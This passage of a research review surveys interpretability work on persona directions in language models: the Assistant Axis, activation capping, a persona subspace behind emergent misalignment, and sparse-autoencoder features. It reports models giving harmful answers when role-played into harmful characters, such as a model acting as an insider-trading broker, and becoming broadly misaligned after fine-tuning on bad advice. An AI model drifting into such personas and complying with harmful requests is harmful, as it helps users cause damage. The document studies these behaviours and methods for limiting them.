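A measurement inside the network might show whether a model that offers Elena sympathy failed to infer the group's norm or inferred it but didn't follow it. Function vectors already provide such a measurement for tasks. The nearest counterpart for norms is a character direction, a direction in a model's activations that tracks or changes how the model behaves as a speaker. A character is broader than a norm, but both should affect answers on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

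### Mapping 275 characters

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) maps such directions in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions whose answers should depend on character, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 replies per role.

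Another model classified each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded those in the last category and calculated the role vector by averaging the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies. They also collected replies to the same questions from each model in its ordinary character.

They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors vary most. The main one was very similar in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The ordinary assistant lay almost at the end, only 3% of the range from the edge, whereas on the next nine directions it was somewhere in the middle. The researchers therefore defined the axis directly:

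Assistant Axis = average activation of the ordinary assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

The dot product of a model's activations with this axis measures how close the model is to its default character.

Steering a model along the axis changes its behaviour. When researchers asked Qwen where it came from while it was playing an economist, its normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end, its answer was that it was born in São Paulo. Part of the axis seems to predate post-training, since steering two base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

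The axis can't represent a particular norm, because it measures only distance from the default. A brusque consultant and a kind one might score the same on it. The researchers also built vectors for 240 traits, such as flippant and diplomatic, which are closer to norms like "be brusque". But they extracted these from written instructions too, so the vectors don't show what a model infers from examples.

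### Which conversations move a model

The researchers tracked how the reading changes during a conversation by having other models play users in 100 conversations per topic, each up to 15 turns long. All three models drifted, as mentioned earlier, in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI, but hardly at all in those about coding and writing. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept a model in its default character, while demands to describe its inner experience moved it away from that character.

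The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. This differs from a norm for which evidence builds up over many turns, although the latest message in a long conversation also reflects what came earlier.

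In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and it answered several unethical questions. After some ordinary questions about investing, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. This resembles the dilution that Dai and Patel found with benign examples. It supports the idea that harmless help can reinforce the default character, but it is only one case.

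The stability in coding conversations may not last in longer ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. It measured behaviour, not activations, so a model could have drifted in tone without moving along the axis.

The direction also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared assistant vectors from other languages with the English one. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.92 for the best-resourced languages and 0.71 for the least-resourced. A monitor calibrated in English would therefore probably be less accurate in other languages.

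### Limiting the movement

A model's position on the axis partly predicts harmful behaviour. The researchers put a model in one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The model's position, measured during the first reply, correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining about 15 to 27% of the variation. The role also matters, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

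The researchers then limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. With v for the axis, scaled to length one, and τ for the lowest reading they allow, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the rule adds 2v, which brings the reading up to 5. If the reading is 7, the rule changes nothing. They set τ near the typical value for ordinary assistant replies and applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

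Before capping, prompts that told the models to play harmful characters produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60%, to roughly 26 to 35%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The default character is therefore only part of what keeps a model from giving harmful answers. Refusal also has its own internal directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that these are partly separate from the directions for moral judgement.

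### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) used character directions to study why training on narrow bad advice affects unrelated answers. The experiments involved training and direct changes to activations, not bad examples in a prompt, so they provide no direct evidence about in-context learning.

The extraction method is still useful for studying norms because it changes the description of the speaker and keeps the words the same. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote a reply under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the same reply through the model twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations therefore comes from the description, not the reply's content.

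For each of four subjects, the main differences spanned a 4-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional space. The overlap between these subspaces averaged 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. This suggests the model represents recklessness in much the same way whether the speaker is discussing code or sport. Writing style explains little of the overlap, since about 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for style.

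Projecting a subspace out means removing the part of the activations that lies in it:

h ← h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. Nadaf did this at selected layers throughout fine-tuning. In a separate test, he added the subspace's direction to the original model, with no fine-tuning:

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice | 27.7% |
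| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace projected out | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace projected out | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona direction added at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. The subspace overlapped with the assistant direction (cosine 0.565), but projecting out only the part perpendicular to that direction still gave 0.0% misalignment. The model's distance from its default character therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

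The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. It may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which would prevent broad misalignment for a less interesting reason. Removing the subspace only after training cut misalignment by about a third, so a trained model may have other ways of expressing it. Nadaf tested only one model, and only after post-training. Extracting the subspace from earlier versions of the model would show when it forms. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers a method that uses third-person descriptions of a character instead of system prompts.

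Work on other models also shows that training on bad advice changes how a model represents character. Vetter and colleagues found that this training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made up to 62% of answers misaligned in ordinary models, and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates of misalignment.

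Emergent misalignment may involve more than a shift towards a worse character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer questionnaires as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. In a Qwen model, the activations for different personas also varied along fewer directions. But training on secure code raised GPT-4o's rate to 48%, so fine-tuning in general accounted for much of the increase.

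### What the assistant shares with the characters it plays

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare speakers in Gemma-3-4B. The model answered emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories that had their own characters. The researchers kept only features that were common, differed between settings and persisted when the wording changed. This left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a late layer.

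At the three layers, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the characters it played, but only 1, 7 and 4 with characters in the stories it wrote. Features that brought out the assistant's traits or identity when researchers steered with them were also active for the played characters, but were nearly absent from the stories in the middle and late layers.

Some of this overlap may come from the choice of messages. A feature for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of replies by every speaker, but a kind janitor would also comfort someone who was upset. A feature for being an artificial system is better evidence, since a dog has no reason to describe itself as one. It was active in 47 to 99% of replies, depending on the character.

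The characters differed from the assistant partly in what the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character rather than as an assistant portraying one. One feature linked to this mode was active in 4% of the assistant's replies, 45% of the teacher's and at least 97% of the other three characters'. In the assistant's replies, it was most common when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), which may be related to the drift along the Assistant Axis in emotional conversations.

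These results fit the role-play explanation of persona examples. If the assistant's features stay active while the model plays a character, it makes sense that GPT-4.1 could call itself Voldemort and still refuse to help silence journalists. But Danilov and colleagues created their characters with a short instruction, and a persona built from examples might have a different structure.

### How character directions compare with function vectors

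| | Function vectors | Character directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Attention-head outputs at the last token of prompts with demonstrations | Usually average activations over whole replies, with and without an instruction to show the trait |
| Location | Certain attention heads; steering tends to work best in early layers | Mostly middle layers; a few attention heads matter most in some small models |
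| What they change | The operation the model applies to the next input | Tone, self-description and willingness to cause harm |
| How far the change spreads | To other wordings of the task and to ordinary sentences | To questions on unrelated subjects |

Function vectors and character directions are extracted differently mostly by convention. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) builds function vectors for 12 tasks by subtracting average activations without demonstrations from average activations with them, which is close to the usual method for finding a character direction. The vectors still worked well when the prompt was reworded, with accuracy falling by less than ten points for plurals, past tenses and opposites in base Llama-3.1-8B.

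The difference in location is better supported, because both kinds of study tested Llama-3.1-8B. Function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8 of the models that Nadaf tested. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced six traits, including malice, flattery and humour, to three attention heads in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, and found a similar group in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. When they disabled the most important heads in Qwen, the traits weakened, but scores for coherence and general knowledge stayed about the same. In larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

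This suggests that character and ability depend on partly different heads. However, Izawa and colleagues did not check whether their heads were also function-vector heads, and none of their tests isolated learning a task from examples. The difference in layers may also come from the extraction methods. Yan and colleagues found usable persona vectors at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they extracted them from lists of statements rather than from instructions.

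A more basic difference may be how much a single position in the prompt can carry. A function vector added at the last token restores most of a model's ability to do a simple task. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the same holds for a character, using instructions such as "As a doctor, review this plan" in three small models. Activations under the full instruction were close to a sum of two effects:

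h_both − h_neither ≈ (h_persona − h_neither) + (h_task − h_neither)

In Gemma-2-2B, the two effects pointed in fairly different directions, with a cosine of 0.17 for longer descriptions of a character. But when Xu subtracted the persona's effect at the last token, 62.5% of replies still contained words typical of the character, compared with 66.7% without the subtraction and 4.2% when the prompt didn't mention the character. The model evidently still used the description earlier in the prompt. Xu scored 80-token replies, while function-vector tests usually score one word, so the difference in results could be partly due to reply length.

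Evidence on how far the effects spread matters most for distinguishing task inference from norm inference, but it is also the hardest to compare. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that persona vectors change behaviour in almost all contexts, but relies mainly on fine-tuning results. Researchers usually add character directions at every token of a reply and then ask broad questions, so a broad effect is easy to see. They usually add function vectors at one token and check one word. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding the vector for opposites throughout a reply to a bereaved person would have no effect or severely disrupt the reply.

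### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have extracted a function vector and a character direction from the same demonstrations. Yan and colleagues come closest, since they used one definition for both kinds of vector, but they took the tasks from word pairs and the personas from statements about the self. They also left steering with the persona vectors to future work. Liu and colleagues extracted a direction from prompts with reckless advice, but it didn't steer the model, and they had no task vector from those prompts to compare it with.

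The experiment needs demonstrations in which the task and the manner vary independently. The assistant could give either the opposite of a word or its French translation, and could be either brusque or kind. Asked for the opposite of "hot", it would say "Cold. Obviously." or "Cold. Gladly!" Write h_OB for the average activations after opposites given brusquely, h_FK for those after French given kindly, and so on. The two vectors are then

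task vector = ½[(h_OB + h_OK) − (h_FB + h_FK)]

manner vector = ½[(h_OB + h_FB) − (h_OK + h_FK)]

Each vector averages over the other factor, so different prompts can't explain any difference between the two vectors. Researchers should extract both vectors at the last token of the prompt and over whole replies, because Xu's results suggest that a single position may miss much of a character.

Next, they would remove the demonstrations and add each vector in turn. The task vector should make the model give the opposite of a new word. If the demonstrations taught a norm, the manner vector should make the reply to the bereaved person colder without making it shorter, and the task vector should not change the reply's warmth. If the manner vector affected only word questions, the model would have learned only a way of answering those questions.

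Ablation would show whether the two effects depend on the same heads. Researchers could restore the brusque demonstrations, disable the top function-vector heads, and ask about both a new word and the bereavement. If the model got the word wrong but still replied coldly to the bereavement, that would suggest the two effects have separate mechanisms. Researchers should also run the reverse test, disabling the heads that make the whole reply colder when their outputs are taken from a brusque prompt instead of a kind one.

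A model could represent the examples as brusque without becoming brusque itself. To check for this, the experiment should also present the same exchanges as a log for the model to proofread. If the manner vector persists under this framing, it probably represents the tone of the text. If it shrinks as the model's reply becomes less brusque, it is a better candidate for a norm the model has adopted.

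The choice of model also matters, because there is no effect to trace unless the demonstrations change the reply about grief. Most of the open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested showed no reliable effect of this kind. Llama-3.3-70B is a reasonable place to start, since it took on personas from biographical examples and already has a published Assistant Axis. With that axis, researchers could also measure whether the manner vector points away from the default assistant or in some other direction.
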